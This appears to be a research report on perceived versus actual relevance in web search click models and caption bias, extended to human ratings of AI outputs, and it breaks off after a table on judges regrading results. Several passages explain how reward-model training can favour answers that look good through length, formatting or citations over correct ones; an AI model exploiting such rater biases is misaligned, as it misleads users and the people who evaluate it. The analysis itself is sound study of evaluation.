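# Perceived and actual relevance: do human raters of AI outputs judge by appearance as searchers do?

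## What do searchers and raters see, and what are they judging?

In research on web search, *perceived relevance* is how relevant a result looks from the little shown on the results page. *Actual relevance* is how well the page itself serves the query once someone has read it. Search companies care about the difference because they learn from clicks, which people make before reading the page itself.

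AI companies also learn from human judgments. They ask people to score a model's answers or choose between them, and use the results to rank models and train new ones. A person comparing two answers may look up every claim, or may go by length, tidy formatting, citations or a confident tone. If many raters judge by appearance, their ratings measure how good an answer looks, much as clicks measure how relevant a page looks. It is far from obvious that many do, since raters see much more than searchers.

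### Captions, clicks and editorial judgments

A results page typically lists ten results. Each has a *caption*, made up of the page's title, its web address and a *snippet*, which is a line or two of text about the page. According to Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, captions are there mainly to let a searcher decide whether a page is relevant without opening it.

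Search engines usually take the snippet from the part of the page that contains the query words. *Presentation of Search Results* (Hearst, 2009) describes an experiment in which 20 people identified relevant documents more accurately, and opened fewer documents, with these snippets than with each document's opening sentences. So the snippets mostly help, but they show only the part of the page that matches the query, and the rest may match much less well. A page can also look less relevant than it is. Hearst notes that searchers seldom choose a page with an uninformative title, however relevant the page is.

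Search engines record what people click. *Eliminating Search Intent Bias in Learning to Rank* (2020) uses a log from AOL's search engine with about 21 million queries from roughly 650,000 people. Each entry gives a user number, a time, the query and, if the person clicked a result, its rank and address. *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (2019) explains that Microsoft's Bing also records the full list of results, the order of the clicks, and the *dwell time*, meaning how long the person stayed on the page. Researchers often treat a stay of more than thirty seconds as a sign of satisfaction.

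Logs of this kind don't record what the searcher thought of the page, though dwell time gives a rough indication. Searchers click before they see the page, when only the caption is visible, and the click depends on more than the caption. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked searchers' eye movements, compared clicks with manual relevance judgments, and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". One bias is that searchers favour the higher of two results when all else is equal. A missing click is also ambiguous. Many participants in the experiment reported in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) clicked on no results, possibly because the snippets had already answered their question.

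The alternative is to pay somebody to read the page. Clarke and colleagues had judgments from independent assessors who graded the pages themselves, not the captions, on a six-point scale. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) similarly require assessors to click on an ordinary web result and grade the page that opens, on a scale from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". Before they give the top grade to a result for a factual query, they must also check that the fact is right.

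Google sometimes sets its assessors two narrower tasks that nearly separate perceived from actual relevance. In one, the assessor grades only the caption's content and may not click through. In the other, the assessor grades only the page and must ignore the caption. The caption grade doesn't quite measure perceived relevance, because the assessor considers how well the caption itself meets the searcher's need, and a caption can make a page look useful without being useful on its own.

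The terms "perceived relevance" and "actual relevance" come from *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009). Chapelle and Zhang worked at Yahoo and wanted to estimate both quantities from clicks. Perceived relevance is that of the title, abstract and address shown on the results page, and actual relevance is that of the page a click opens. They write that the two correlate strongly but differ in many cases. They also explain that a search engine might use clicks rather than editors' labels because clicks cost much less and reflect changes on the web. Editors' labels become outdated when, for example, a new election changes the right page for "presidential election".

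### Scores, choices and votes

People rate AI outputs in several formats, including numerical scores. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, crowdworkers wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four models and scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. After each conversation, PRISM participants also graded their top-rated answer on seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness. The factuality grade measures how factual the answer seemed to the participant.

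In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is simpler than scoring because the rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 70 means, but it records less information. Picking the less bad of two wrong answers leaves the same record as picking the better of two good ones.

An *arena* is a public website that ranks models by votes from anyone who visits. The visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. In this report, *rater* means both these voters and paid annotators.

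Ratings also feed into training. Developers first fit a *reward model*, which predicts from the text of an answer how people would rate it. With pairwise data, the usual recipe gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training then adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Next, the model that developers want to improve writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The truth of an answer affects this process only to the extent that raters noticed it.

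### Judging what is hidden by what is visible

The *lens model* is a standard way for psychologists to describe how people judge something they cannot observe. Egon Brunswik developed it in his work on visual perception. His student Kenneth Hammond first applied it outside perception in 1955, when he used it to describe clinical judgment (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

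The *criterion* is what a person is trying to judge, such as tomorrow's weather. The judge cannot see it but can see *cues*, such as today's temperature, each of which is an imperfect sign of the criterion. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) picture the cues as a lens, with lines connecting them to the criterion on one side and to the judgment on the other. Each line to the criterion represents *cue validity*, which is how strongly the cue is related to the criterion, and each line to the judgment represents *cue use*, which is how much weight the cue has in the judgment.

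Hammond's example was a study of ten clinical psychologists, who estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the criterion, the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, was 0.47. Because the study covered both sides of the lens, Hammond could also examine the sources of error. Some clinicians relied on invalid cues, and "others neglected the valid ones".

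Hammond and his colleagues later turned the picture into an equation, which Ledyard Tucker simplified in 1964. Its main part is a product of three numbers:

$$r_a \approx G \times R_e \times R_s$$

Here $r_a$ is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. $R_e$ is how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the criterion. $R_s$ is how well a linear combination of the same cues predicts the judgments, so it reflects how consistently the judge applies a rule. $G$ is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the criterion. The full equation adds a term for non-linear patterns shared by the judgments and the criterion, which is negligible in most tasks.

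As an invented example, if $R_e$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.9, $G$ is 0.5 and the non-linear term is ignored, accuracy is 0.36. Perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.40, while perfect weights would raise it to 0.72. A judge can be very consistent and still have the wrong weights, and a panel of judges can share those wrong weights and agree with one another.

Clarke and colleagues give an example of how captions can mislead. They searched for "kids online games" and looked at the top three results. The third caption had every query word in its address and, in order, in its title, and its snippet was nearly twice as long as the first one's. It led to a single game on the site of the Centers for Disease Control that couldn't fairly be called an online game. The second caption had no snippet, but it led to a large collection of online games. In the terms of the lens model, the matching words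 and the snippet are cues to the criterion, which is the page's actual relevance, and a searcher who relied on those cues would have opened the worst of the three pages.

One miss like this proves little about how searchers weigh cues, though. Matching words may be a good sign of relevance on most results pages, even if they were misleading here. Checking whether searchers trust a cue too much, or whether it just failed this time, requires many captions and a judgment of each page to compare them with.

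The same reasoning applies to an AI answer. Suppose somebody asks a model whether home office costs can reduce their tax bill. One answer is correct and two plain sentences long. The other has eight bullet points, a firm tone and links to two rulings that have nothing to do with the advice. A rater who doesn't follow the links sees length, layout, tone and the number of citations, and has to infer from them whether the advice is sound.

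Now suppose that tax experts check a few hundred such answers and grade each out of 100, and that raters who have checked nothing grade the same answers on the same scale. In this made-up case, every extra 100 words goes with 2 more points from the experts and 6 more from the raters. Length has some validity, since longer answers do tend to cover more. But the raters give it three times the weight it deserves. Of two answers that differ by 300 words, they will on average put the longer one 18 points ahead where the experts would put it 6 points ahead. (If the raters merely spread their scores more widely than the experts, every good cue would show the same inflation, so it is worth comparing length with other cues before blaming length.)

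### What is out of sight when the whole answer is in view

The analogy between searchers and raters is imperfect. A searcher chooses a result from its caption and can see the page itself with one click. A rater usually has the whole answer on the screen, with nothing more to open, but cannot see whether it is true, whether its sources support it or whether it leaves out something important.

*Apparent quality*, the counterpart of perceived relevance, is how good an AI output seems to a rater who has not checked it. *Actual quality*, the counterpart of actual relevance, is how correct, supported and useful the output proves to be when somebody checks it. A *surface feature* is any property a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, bold text or the number of citations.

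The gap between perceived and actual relevance may shrink when raters can read the whole answer, because they can notice contradictions and recognise mistakes in fields they know. But to find out whether a cited ruling exists, they have to look outside the answer, and they can submit a score without doing so.

Raters' preference for long or well-formatted answers does not by itself show that they judge by appearance, because such answers may really be better. The gap between perceived and actual relevance carries over from search only if surface features raise ratings *by more than their link to actual quality warrants*. Testing this requires data from both sides of the lens, actual quality as well as ratings, and much rating data covers only the ratings. In Hammond's second study, clinicians predicted patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia from psychological tests. No objective outcome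 was available, so he could only measure how far two clinicians agreed. Dhami and Mumpower call this the single-system design. Arena votes have the same limit when the answers are not checked, and so does the PRISM analysis. Chen and colleagues found that longer answers drew higher scores and that raters perceived them as more factual, but they measured only text features and perceptions and did not independently test accuracy.

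When the truth is known, researchers can compare the cues judges use with the cues that predict it. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports such a comparison for language models judging whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all the models took long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored the most valid single cue, the use of first-person pronouns (−0.33). These results are for models, and human raters might do better or worse.

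An experimenter can also add padding, bullet points or irrelevant citations to an answer without changing its claims, and see whether ratings go up. The edit doesn't make the answer more accurate, so any gain comes from appearance or from a real improvement in readability. Numbered steps, for example, can make correct instructions easier to follow, and usefulness is part of actual quality. Researchers therefore have to decide how much ease of reading is worth before calling a preference for lists an error, and careful researchers could disagree about that.

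## How can click logs separate an attractive result from a satisfying one?

Anyone who wants to learn from clicks which pages were good has to account for each result's position and caption. Researchers worked on position first, and the models they built for it later let them estimate satisfaction as well.

### What searchers look at before they click

Researchers call the preference for higher-ranked results *position bias*. Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The students looked at the first and second captions about equally often but clicked far more often on the first.

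That could just be good judgment, since Google usually puts the better result first. So the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the rankings for two of three groups. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole list reversed. Separate judges ranked the captions by how promising they looked.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer 2007 account of the experiment, Joachims, Granka and colleagues counted the searches in which a student clicked only one of the top two results. When the judges preferred the first caption, students in the normal and swapped groups chose it 34 times and the second caption twice. When the judges preferred the second caption, students chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times. The groups were small, but the effect is statistically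 significant in both.

Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. With the reversed ranking, students clicked on captions that the judges thought less promising, with an average place of 2.45 in the judges' order, compared with 2.10 with the normal ranking. A mediocre result can therefore get a click because the results around it are worse.

A click works better as a comparison between results, since it doesn't show that a page is relevant in any absolute sense. Suppose somebody clicks on the first, third and fifth results. People mostly read from the top down, so this person probably saw the second and fourth results and skipped them. Joachims and colleagues infer that the third result is better than the second, and that the fifth is better than the second and fourth. They infer nothing from the click on the first result, which may be due entirely to its position. In the first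 round of the experiment, these inferred preferences agreed with a judge's preference between captions 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges.

In the second round, judges also read the pages. The preferences inferred from clicks agreed with judgments of the captions 83.1% of the time and with judgments of the pages 78.2% of the time. Joachims and colleagues tried several rules for turning clicks into preferences. For four of them, agreement was lower for pages than for captions, by about 3 percentage points on average, but no single drop was statistically significant.

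The exception was a rule that ranks a result clicked later above one clicked earlier on the same list. It matched judgments of the captions 46.9% of the time, no better than chance, but matched judgments of the pages 64.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, with margins of error around 15 points, but it makes sense. If a page is worse than its caption suggested, the searcher comes back and tries something else. What people do after a click may therefore reveal something about the page.

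The participants were young, well educated and used to searching, and they used one search engine, so other people may click differently. Preferences from skipped results are also biased, because they always favour a lower result over a higher one. Chapelle and Zhang point out that a ranking function trained on them tends to learn the reverse of the existing ranking.

### Two simpler models

A *click model* is a set of probabilities meant to explain which results people click on. In their paper on *CLAX*, a software library for click models, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) trace most such models back to two.

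In the *position-based model*, a click requires that the searcher looks at a given rank and finds the result there attractive:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{rank examined}) \times P(\text{result attractive})$$

If 20% of searchers look at the fifth result and 10% of all searchers click on it, then half of those who saw it found it attractive. To separate how often a result is seen from how attractive it is, a researcher needs logs in which the same result appears at different ranks. This happens often enough because search engines keep changing their rankings.

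This approach goes wrong when one result makes the others unnecessary. Chapelle and Zhang give the example of British searches for "myspace". When www.myspace.com came first, 97% of searches led to a click on it. When it came second, below uk.myspace.com, only 11% did. Results in first place normally get about twice the clicks of results in second place, so a model of this kind predicted that www.myspace.com would be clicked in only 21% of searches when it came first. The model attributed the lack of clicks in second place to the page itself, when most searchers had already found what they wanted in the result above.

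The *cascade model* takes the other results into account. It assumes that the searcher reads down from the top, clicks on the first result that looks relevant and stops. This explains why the second result gets fewer clicks when the first is good, but it can't explain searches with more than one click or none.

Neither model has any room for disappointment. In both of them "relevant" means that the result looked worth a click.

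### Adding satisfaction

The model that Chapelle and Zhang proposed in 2009 is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, meaning a chain of linked probabilities in which events at one rank affect the next. Each rank *i* has four yes-or-no variables:

- $E_i$, examination: the searcher looks at the result.
- $A_i$, attraction: the caption appeals to the searcher.
- $C_i$, click: the searcher opens the page.
- $S_i$, satisfaction: the page gives the searcher what they wanted.

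The log records only the clicks. The other three variables are hidden, and the model links them as follows.

The searcher always examines the first result. A click happens exactly when the searcher examines a result and its caption appeals to them. After a click, the page either satisfies them or doesn't. A satisfied searcher stops. An unsatisfied one, whether they clicked or not, goes on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up. Nobody skips a result and examines a later one. In symbols, for a given result and query:

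$$P(A_i=1)=a \qquad P(S_i=1 \mid C_i=1)=s \qquad P(E_{i+1}=1 \mid E_i=1, S_i=0)=\gamma$$

The persistence γ has the same value for everybody, while *a* and *s* differ from result to result. Chapelle and Zhang define the relevance *r* of a result as the probability that somebody who examines it ends up satisfied. Since satisfaction requires a click, this is a product:

$$r = P(S=1 \mid E=1) = P(C=1 \mid E=1) \times P(S=1 \mid C=1) = a \times s$$

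In an invented example, result X has an enticing caption and a thin page, with *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3. Result Y has a dull caption and a good page, with *a* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8. If 1,000 people look at X, 600 click and 180 of them leave satisfied, so *r* is 0.18. If 1,000 people look at Y, only 300 click but 240 of them leave satisfied, so *r* is 0.24. Even after a perfect correction for position, a search engine that ranked by clicks alone would wrongly put X above Y, although Y satisfies a third more people.

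Real results can also differ in this way. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) gives the example of people who search for "yahoo". Few of them want the question-and-answer site answers.yahoo.com, but it is perfect for those who do. In Chapelle and Zhang's terms, the site has a low *a* and a high *s*.

*s* describes only the people who chose to click, and they are the ones most likely to want the page. If everybody who typed "yahoo" had to open answers.yahoo.com, a much smaller share of them would be satisfied. *r* also differs somewhat from the relevance an assessor would find by reading the page, because it still depends partly on appearance. A page can't get a high *r* on appearance alone, but an excellent page with an uninviting caption gets a low *r* because few people open it.

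### Reading satisfaction from the last click

The model uses stopping as evidence that the searcher was satisfied. If a searcher opens the second result, then the fifth, and stops, the model counts the second as unsatisfying and the fifth as possibly satisfying.

With γ set to 1, so that unsatisfied searchers never give up, estimating *a* and *s* takes only counting. Chapelle and Zhang treat the last click as the one that satisfied the searcher. They assume that the searcher examined everything down to that result and nothing below it. For each result and query:

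$$a = \frac{\text{searches with a click on the result}}{\text{searches with the result at or above the last click}} \qquad s = \frac{\text{searches in which its click was the last}}{\text{searches with a click on the result}}$$

They also add small constants to the counts, so that a result with only three clicks doesn't get an extreme score. Suppose X was at or above the last click in 100 searches, people clicked on it in 60 of them, and it was the last click in 18. Then *a* is 60/100 = 0.6 and *s* is 18/60 = 0.3, as in the example above. Y's counts would be 100, 30 and 24.

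The weakness of this method is that people also stop because they are fed up. Of the 60 people who opened X, 42 were disappointed, and the count of 18 is right only if all 42 went on to click on something else. If half of them closed the browser instead, X gets 39 last clicks, which raises *s* to 0.65 and *r* to 0.39. Y has only 6 disappointed visitors, so if half of them also leave, its *r* rises only to 0.27 and X is ahead again. As more people give up, the estimate of *s* approaches 1 for every result, and *r* approaches a measure of attractiveness alone.

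A γ below 1 allows for this. A last click can then mean either satisfaction or surrender, and the log doesn't show which. Chapelle and Zhang use a standard procedure called *expectation-maximization*. It starts from rough values of *a* and *s*, works out how probable each explanation is for every search, recalculates *a* and *s* from those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. If X has an *s* of 0.3 and half of its disappointed visitors click on nothing else, the probability that a last click on X means satisfaction is

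$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

so each last click adds 0.46 of a satisfied searcher to the count for X, where the simple method adds a whole one.

Setting γ to 0.9 predicted clicks best, and γ = 1 did only slightly worse. Chapelle and Zhang take this as a sign that searchers are persistent. They excluded the roughly 3% of searches in which people clicked out of order, such as on the fourth result and then the second, because the model does not allow them.

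### How well the model did

Chapelle and Zhang first tested their model's estimates of attraction. They took 58 million UK search sessions, covering 682,000 different queries, and looked for results that had appeared both in first place and lower down. They hid the sessions with the result in first place, estimated *a* from the rest, and compared it with the click rate in the hidden sessions. The two should match, since everyone examines the first result. Their model predicted these rates better than the position-based and cascade models did. For www.myspace.com, it predicted a click rate of 95%, and the actual rate was 97%.

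Chapelle and Zhang did not test *s* this way. They say its quality is difficult to assess, because held-out clicks don't show who was satisfied.

They tested *r* indirectly by ranking results with it and comparing the ranking with editors' grades of the pages. They had 44.5 million sessions for 3,153 queries with such grades, and for the main comparison they kept the 392 queries with at least ten well-observed results. They measured agreement with *NDCG* (normalized discounted cumulative gain) over the top five results. NDCG is 1 when the best-graded results come first, in order of grade, and mistakes near the top lower it most.

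| Ranking method | NDCG, top five |
|---|---|
| Logistic position model | 0.705 |
| Cascade model | 0.730 |
| Chapelle and Zhang's model, *a* only | 0.744 |
| Chapelle and Zhang's model, *a* × *s* | 0.748 |
| Typical search engine ranking function | 0.795 |

Clicks alone came within about 6% of the ranking function in the last row, which used hundreds of signals and a large set of editors' grades. In another test, a ranking function trained only on click-derived preferences did 4% worse than one trained on editors' judgments, and training on both did 2% better than training on editors' judgments alone. Clicks evidently carry a lot of information about the pages behind the captions.

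Chapelle and Zhang also compared pairs of results directly. In 20% of the pairs, the clicks favoured one result and the editors the other. Besides mistakes by the editors, Chapelle and Zhang found several reasons for these disagreements.

Popularity was one reason searchers' clicks differed from editors' judgments. Editors thought Adobe's home page was the best result for "adobe", but most searchers clicked the link to Acrobat Reader. For "bank of america", editors chose the bank's home page and searchers chose the online banking page. The searchers weren't misled by captions. They knew what they wanted, and arguably the editors had guessed wrong.

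Other disagreements did come from appearance. Some captions made a page look much better or worse than it was. People searching for "travel insurance" clicked on well-known insurers more often than on small specialists, although travel cover is a small part of the well-known insurers' business and the editors considered the specialists more relevant. That preference isn't clearly a mistake, since a familiar name may be a fair sign that an insurer will pay out.

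The 20% figure therefore doesn't measure the gap between perceived and actual relevance. Chapelle and Zhang don't say how many pairs each reason accounts for, and some disagreement would remain even if everyone read every page. In the Cornell experiment, when two judges each had a preference between two pages, they disagreed about 14% of the time.

### A small gap or a bad estimate?

In the table, ranking by attraction alone (*a*) instead of attraction times satisfaction (*a* × *s*) lowered ranking quality by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. If captions often misled people, ranking by attraction alone should have done much worse.

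Accounting for *s* may seldom change the order of results. The drop of 3 points in the Cornell experiment also suggests this. *s* changes the order of two results only when the less attractive one is more satisfying by a factor larger than the gap in attractiveness. X was twice as attractive as Y, so Y had to be more than twice as satisfying to overtake it. Differences of that size may be rare among results that a working search engine has already chosen for its first page.

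The other possibility is that the estimates of *s* were too poor to help, and Chapelle and Zhang's follow-up supports this. Their original model covered only the ten results and ignored clicks elsewhere on the page, so it treated someone who opened the tenth result, disliked it and clicked "next" as satisfied. To fix this, they added two imaginary results, one for everything above the real results, such as advertisements and spelling suggestions, and one for the links at the bottom. Ranking quality rose from 0.748 to 0.765. Leaving out *s* now reduced ranking quality by 1.2%, a statistically significant loss and a worthwhile difference in a field where a 2% gain counts as substantial. Measuring satisfaction better had more than doubled its apparent importance.

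The comparison also makes attraction alone look slightly better than it is. The "*a* only" ranking used values of *a* from the full model, which had already used satisfaction to estimate which users examined the lower results. The cascade model, which equates a click with satisfaction, scored 0.730. Its treatment of satisfaction does not explain all of that shortfall, because the model could learn only from searches with exactly one click.

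Together these results suggest a real gap, modest on average and probably somewhat larger than the first test showed. Ranking by attraction could also do badly on a few of the 392 queries without changing the average much. The test included only queries with plenty of clicks, so it doesn't cover rare ones. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2011), also at Yahoo, studied rare queries in *Modeling Perceived Relevance for Tail Queries without Click-Through Data* and predicted only *a*, from the captions. They considered it too hard to model what happens after a click without clicks to learn from.

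A model that predicts clicks well may not rank pages as experts would. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used four methods to study data from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found strong position bias with each. Correcting for this bias made their models better at predicting clicks, but didn't consistently bring their rankings closer to experts' grades. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, agreed with the experts better than any model they had trained on clicks. They suggest that annotators and searchers may find different pages relevant. Another possible cause is that the experts graded many weaker pages that searchers never saw on the first results page. The corrections dealt only with position, so they don't test Chapelle and Zhang's idea of satisfaction.

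Hager and colleagues have since trained Chapelle and Zhang's model, among others, on more than a billion Baidu sessions. On a smaller part of the data, models descended from the cascade model ranked pages well, judged by the experts' grades. But a model's accuracy in predicting clicks was still a poor guide to how well it ranked pages. A close fit to the clicks is therefore weak evidence that a model estimates satisfaction accurately.

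Search pages have also changed in a way that makes it harder to infer satisfaction from clicks. Under the 2009 model, a person who doesn't click cannot be satisfied. Chapelle and Zhang listed this as something to fix, since a snippet alone can answer a question. Many results pages now open with an AI overview, a generated answer above the ordinary results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that a long visit to a page below the overview is ambiguous. The overview may have failed to answer the question, or it may have answered it and made the searcher curious about something related. They measured satisfaction with the overviews by asking people to rate it on a five-point scale, and collected ratings for about 7,100 searches.

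## How often do captions mislead, and which features do it?

Click models estimate how attractive a result is, but not what makes it attractive. To find that out, some researchers have searched logs for results that got surprisingly many clicks and examined their captions. Others have paid judges to grade a result from its caption, then grade it again after reading the page. Comparing the two grades also gives a direct estimate of how often captions mislead.

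### When a result gets more clicks than the one above it

Searchers favour higher results, but sometimes a result gets more clicks than the one directly above it, which Clarke and colleagues call a *clickthrough inversion*. For "kids online games", for example, searchers on Microsoft's Windows Live seemed to prefer the result in fourth place.

An inversion can mean that the search engine put two pages in the wrong order and searchers noticed, or that the captions misled them. To see how far relevance explains inversions, Clarke and colleagues took 1,811 queries with graded pages and sampled more than 100,000 clicks over four days. They counted only a person's first click after each query because they wanted first impressions of the captions. They found 355 inversions in which assessors had graded both pages.

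White and Horvitz, in *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, later made the same comparison with Bing logs from 2012, using only searches for medical symptoms, such as "stomach pain". (White had also worked on the earlier study.)

| Which page was more relevant? | Clarke and colleagues, 355 inversions | White and Horvitz, 2,278 inversions |
|---|---|---|
| The lower one, which got more clicks | 33.5% | 29.3% |
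| Neither | 37.7% | 43.1% |
| The higher one, which got fewer clicks | 28.7% | 27.6% |

Excluding ties, the page with more clicks was the better one 54% of the time in the earlier study and 52% in the later one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. So relevance explains few of these inversions, and something else must have drawn people to the lower result.

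The 29% applies only to the 355 inversions, so it is not the rate at which captions mislead searchers in general. Ten results make nine neighbouring pairs, so the 1,811 queries could have supplied about 16,000 pairs, and the 355 were unusual cases. Inversions also miss many misleading captions. If a poor page with an enticing caption is already in first place, it gets the most clicks, as first results usually do, and no inversion appears.

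The table also lacks a baseline. Search engines are designed to rank better pages higher, so in ordinary pairs the higher page should be better more often than the lower one. Suppose it were better in 40% of ordinary pairs and worse in 20%. An inversion would then be evidence for the lower page, because it would shift the odds from two to one against that page to roughly even. Neither study reports the split for ordinary pairs, so it's impossible to say how much the clicks revealed about which page was better.

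### Which features attract clicks

Clarke and colleagues then asked which caption features were associated with inversions. They collected nearly 5,000 inversions over three days. For each, they looked for a control pair of neighbouring results at the same ranks, with similar numbers of clicks but more clicks on the higher result.

For example, in 357 of the inversions, only one of the two captions contained the word "official", and in 215 of those (60.2%) it was the lower caption. Among the controls, it was the lower caption in 133 of 348 such pairs (38.2%). If "official" had no connection with clicks, the two percentages should be about the same.

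| Feature that the lower caption has and the higher one lacks, or has less of | Inversions | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Address consisting of the query, as in www.query.com | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| The word "official" | 60.2% | 38.2% |
| Readable snippet | 54.7% | 39.2% |
| Few slashes in the address | 55.2% | 43.9% |
| Words suggesting a picture gallery | 59.1% | 48.4% |
| Query words in the title | 58.8% | 48.5% |
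| Any snippet at all | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Short address | 50.6% | 43.7% |

Twelve of the fifteen features Clarke and colleagues tested made a statistically significant difference. Query words mattered most clearly in the title. When the researchers counted query words across the title and snippet together, the difference shrank to 59.2% against 55.4%, which could be chance.

The evidence on readability is weaker than it appears in the table. Clarke and colleagues called a snippet readable if the 100 most common English words made up more than 40% of the caption, and unreadable if they made up less than 10%. The idea is that words like "the" and "and" are more common in real sentences than in a jumble of keywords. Clarke and colleagues had not validated this measure, and only 174 pairs contained one readable and one unreadable caption.

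Several of the features tend to occur together. A company's home page usually has a short address that often matches the query, and its title may well include "official". Clarke and colleagues tested one feature at a time, so their results don't show which of these features people respond to.

Clarke and colleagues also ranked individual words by how strongly each was associated with more or fewer clicks. The top two, "encyclopedia" and "wikipedia", were associated with fewer, as was "free". All three words appeared in the titles of Wikipedia articles, so this is probably one effect. It surprised the researchers, who didn't explain it, and White and Horvitz found it again in medical searches. Perhaps people were avoiding Wikipedia, or perhaps both search engines ranked it too high for people who wanted something other than an encyclopedia article.

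Grades of the pages would help to decide between these explanations, but this part of the study didn't use any. In lens model terms, it measured cue use, not cue validity. Searchers may be right to favor the word "official", since someone who wants a company's own site is usually better off there than on an imitation.

Kang and colleagues looked for attractive words in a similar way, using the attraction estimates from Chapelle and Zhang's model. For each popular query, they compared the titles of the two most attractive results with those of the two least attractive, and picked the words that best separated the two groups. They wanted to predict perceived relevance, so they didn't need to check whether results with those words were actually more relevant.

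In *Beyond Position Bias*, Yue, Roehrig and Patel investigated whether attractive captions inflate perceived relevance. They report substantial evidence that clicks are biased towards results with more attractive titles. Search engines often print query words in bold, which makes some captions more eye-catching than others. According to White and Horvitz, the study ran on Google's search engine and defined attractiveness by the bold words in titles and snippets. The blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) describes the experiments as A/B tests, in which different searchers get different versions of a page.

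The blog post also notes the paper's observation that people click on the last result on the page much more than one would expect. The blogger attributes this to people often jumping to the bottom instead of reading down the list, which would cause inversions there whatever the captions looked like. This may account for some of the 355 inversions, but it can't easily account for the differences between features, because the controls came from the same ranks.

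### Alarming words in medical searches

White and Horvitz suspected that fear also draws people to a caption. They started from 60 symptoms in a medical dictionary, added synonyms such as "belly ache" for abdominal pain, and found 189,346 matching queries from 37,642 people in two months of Bing logs. They then compared 2,278 inversions with matched controls, as in the earlier study.

When only one caption in a pair mentioned cancer, it was the lower one in 62.0% of inversions and 28.6% of controls. The figures were 68.6% and 45.0% for "malignant", and 61.8% and 41.8% for "severe" and similar words. "Mild" and similar words had the opposite effect, at 20.0% of inversions and 66.7% of controls. Some of these comparisons rest on few pairs, with about 50 inversions and 50 controls for cancer and only 21 controls for "mild".

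White and Horvitz's list of serious illnesses gives a broader, more reliable measure. In more than 900 pairs, only one of the two captions mentioned an illness on the list. It was the lower caption in 59.2% of these inversions and 49.0% of the controls. For a similar list of harmless explanations, such as caffeine withdrawal, the figures were 52.1% and 48.0%, not a significant difference. So alarming captions do attract clicks, but the typical effect is much smaller than the one for "cancer".

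They also recorded the cursor movements of a random 1% of Bing users over 25 days, which included 2,070 symptom queries. They assumed a person was reading a caption if the cursor stayed on it for between one and thirty seconds. They sampled equally from all ten result positions to remove the effect of rank. People clicked 28.5% of the time after resting the cursor on a caption that named a serious illness and no harmless explanation, compared with 10.6% when the caption named neither.

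It is unclear whether these clicks are mistakes. On average, eight of the top ten pages mentioned a serious illness somewhere, but only 1.34 of the ten captions did. Somebody who picks the caption with "heart attack" in it could have read about heart attacks on most of the other pages too. But pages whose captions named a serious illness were more likely to mention one before any harmless explanation (44%, compared with 19% of pages whose captions didn't).

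White and Horvitz think anxious searchers neglect how rare serious illnesses are. That is plausible, but a person with chest pain also has good reason to read about heart attacks first, since overlooking one would be far worse than wasting a click. White and Horvitz acknowledge that they can't tell from logs why people clicked.

The clicks may have changed the rankings. Captions that named serious illnesses were concentrated near the top of the results, but pages that mentioned serious illnesses were spread fairly evenly over the ten places, so the content of the pages doesn't explain the pattern. White and Horvitz suspect a loop in which alarming captions get more clicks, the search engine uses those clicks to move the results up, and the higher position brings still more clicks. They couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the weights in Bing's ranking formula. They propose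 giving less weight to clicks that anxiety probably caused.

White and Horvitz found signs that the name of the source matters too. WebMD, a popular health site, attracted clicks, while MedlinePlus, from the US National Library of Medicine, lost them, so searchers were evidently not just following authority. White and Horvitz also cite a 2012 study by Ieong and colleagues, in which a result's web domain could reverse people's preference between captions about a quarter of the time.

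### Grading the caption, then the page

Estimating how often captions mislead requires judging ordinary results, not just the odd ones. In *Less is Less*, Kazai, Mitra and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 random queries from Bing's logs and about 12,000 results for them. Experienced judges, paid by the hour by Microsoft, graded each result on a five-point scale from its title, address and snippet. The same judge then saw the page and graded the result again. Judges who kept their grade also said whether they had needed the page to confirm it.

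Kazai and colleagues report that the page was useful in 48% of cases, that judges changed the grade in 59% of those, and that 54% of the changes were downward. Multiplying these out gives the shares of all results:

| After seeing the page, the judge... | Share of all results |
|---|---|
| lowered the grade | about 15% |
| raised the grade | about 13% |
| kept the grade, but had needed the page to confirm it | about 20% |
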